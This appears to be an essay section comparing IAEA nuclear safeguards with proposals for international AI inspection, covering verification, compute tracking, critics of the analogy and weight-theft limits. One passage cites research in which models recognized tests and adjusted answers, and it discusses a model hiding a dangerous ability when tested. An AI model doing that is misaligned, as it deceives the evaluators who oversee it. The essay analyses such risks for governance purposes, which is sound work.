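Uranium's enrichment level gives inspectors some evidence of its owner's intentions. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons designers want about 90%, so a state that enriches to 60% has to explain why. AI has no comparable scale. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that no narrow capability or mode of operation separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A model that searches a program for security flaws does the same computation whether the customer wants to repair them or break in. Inspectors could learn more by reading the requests, but that would expose every customer's private business, and the text might not show the purpose.

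A model's abilities are harder still to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI or other technologies, including IAEA safeguards. It rates the agency's accountability as strong because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios. AI capabilities, Rost writes, "have no equivalent". A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Testing a model for an expert skill may also require an expert, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb.

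If a model has a dangerous ability and each test has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, 60 tests will all miss it less than 5% of the time. But Rost cites research in which leading models recognized tests with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. If a model hides the ability whenever it recognizes a test, many of the 60 results will be wrong for the same reason, and more tests will add little.

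Nuclear inspectors can't prove that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, but they can show that a particular sample of uranium isn't weapons-grade. If it is enriched to only 4%, its owner would need an enrichment plant to make it weapons-grade. When a test fails to elicit a dangerous capability from an AI model, the model may still have that capability, and its owner may need only a better prompt to elicit it.

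### Research that the Protocol leaves out

The Additional Protocol has a similar gap. Under Article 18, states do not have to declare theoretical or basic scientific research, such as a physicist's study of how neutrons behave in uranium. Inspectors also cannot examine what engineers remember from a closed program.

Secrecy hasn't protected such knowledge well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Ord, describes how Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, where the project designed the first atomic bombs.

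This gap is tolerable in nuclear safeguards because a state that knows how to build a bomb still needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium. Producing it requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which inspectors can look for. Similarly, someone who knows how to train a leading AI model still needs thousands of chips. But anyone who already has the model's weights can run it on a few servers, so exempting weights from inspection is more like exempting finished weapons than exempting knowledge of physics.

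Some proposals would therefore go further than the Protocol. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both large training runs and dangerous AI research. Chip tracking would help enforce the limit on training. Enforcing the limit on research would mean examining small experiments, notes and conversations, which the Protocol's negotiators chose not to cover even for nuclear physics.

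### The case against the nuclear comparison

Critics cite many of these differences to argue that governments should not model AI oversight on the IAEA at all. Horowitz and Kahn make the fullest case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They see the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can do without. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers move them, China can eventually make its own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Good open-weight models would weaken the cartel further, since many military and commercial users would have no reason to stockpile advanced chips.

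Gomes reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to finish the example run in a little over six months.

This objection is stronger against a system that denies countries AI than against one that only requires declarations. Daley's rule lets both governments train whatever they like. A smuggled chip would still undermine it by escaping the registry. If China learned to make good chips, the inspectorate could still work, but it would need access to Chinese factories as well.

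Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even an old nuclear weapon changes a country's position as soon as the country has it, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The IAEA's significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb. No number of FLOP marks a similar step, so negotiators would have less to guide their choice of an inspection threshold and would have to revise it more often. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create such a step but consider the idea unproven. They would rather work through bodies like those that set standards for aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

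Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states accepted nuclear inspections because they agreed that the danger was real and understood what it was. He saw no such agreement about AI, partly because nobody had established a credible way it could destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also objected that private companies dominate the field and that AI is too intangible to safeguard like nuclear material. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) likewise doubts that IAEA-style verification could work on something intangible.

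More people inside the industry now take the danger seriously. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. The Security Council meeting in September showed that governments still disagree about it, so Stewart's political condition remains unmet, although an agreement like Daley's would initially need only two governments to share a view of the danger.

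### What supporters of inspection reply

Supporters of inspection accept that a model is information but point out that making one is a physical process. Ansari says computing power is practical to govern because inspectors can detect it, governments can restrict it, and anyone can count it. A policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague expresses doubt that IAEA methods transfer easily but calls computing power the most tangible part of AI. Baker and colleagues cover mass deployment as well as training but deliberately exclude small-scale work.

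A rival could not secretly use a stolen copy of a model to serve the public on a large scale, because the service would need too many chips to hide. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight per token, a third of the training figure. If 100 million people each received 10,000 tokens a day from the example model, the service would need roughly 93,000 chips running at 10% of their peak speed, not counting those needed to process prompts.

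It would let a small group use the model, though. Serving a hundred people 100,000 tokens each per day would take about one chip's worth of arithmetic and two servers to hold the weights. Whether the reply works depends on the harm a government fears. Replacing a country's programmers or running a huge research effort would take many chips, but finding a flaw in a power company's software might not.

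Operators can also limit the traffic leaving a data center to slow the theft of model weights. Suppose a site sends its customers a million tokens (about 4 megabytes) a second, and a gateway caps traffic at that rate. Copying Kimi K3's weights would take 16 days even if a thief replaced every answer with a piece of them, and more than four years if the thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic. The protection weakens as sites grow. At 200 million tokens a second, a thief using the same 1% could copy the weights in about eight days.

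A limit like this suits owners who want to protect their models from theft, but it would help less against an owner who wants a secret copy. Companies also have good reasons to send weights to their other data centers, so an agreement would have to allow declared transfers. The limit has to be in place before training ends, and guards still have to check for hard drives at the door.

Another reply is that governments can borrow nuclear tools without copying the IAEA. Hatz found that many of the 43 works use the comparison for purposes that don't require close similarity, such as describing strategic problems or learning what would fail. Krawec takes this approach by looking for counterparts to individual IAEA tools. Ansari borrows the standard of proof used for IAEA seals, arguing that AI hardware need not be tamper-proof if inspectors can tell afterward that someone has tampered with it.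 This standard works well for chips and meters but not for weights, because someone can copy a file without breaking a seal.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes human auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies. They could ask what a job was for, read the distillation team's plans and find out where the company keeps its weights, none of which a meter can show. They would also see almost every secret the company has, which would worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy.

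A forum discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests treating a refusal of access as grounds for coercion, up to destroying the facility, and compares this with how enrichment plants are treated. The comparison depends on such plants being very hard to hide, but Iraq hid its enrichment effort before 1991, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's newest plant is. Coercion would also achieve less against a finished model, because attacking a data center can stop a training run, but the weights may already be on a drive elsewhere.
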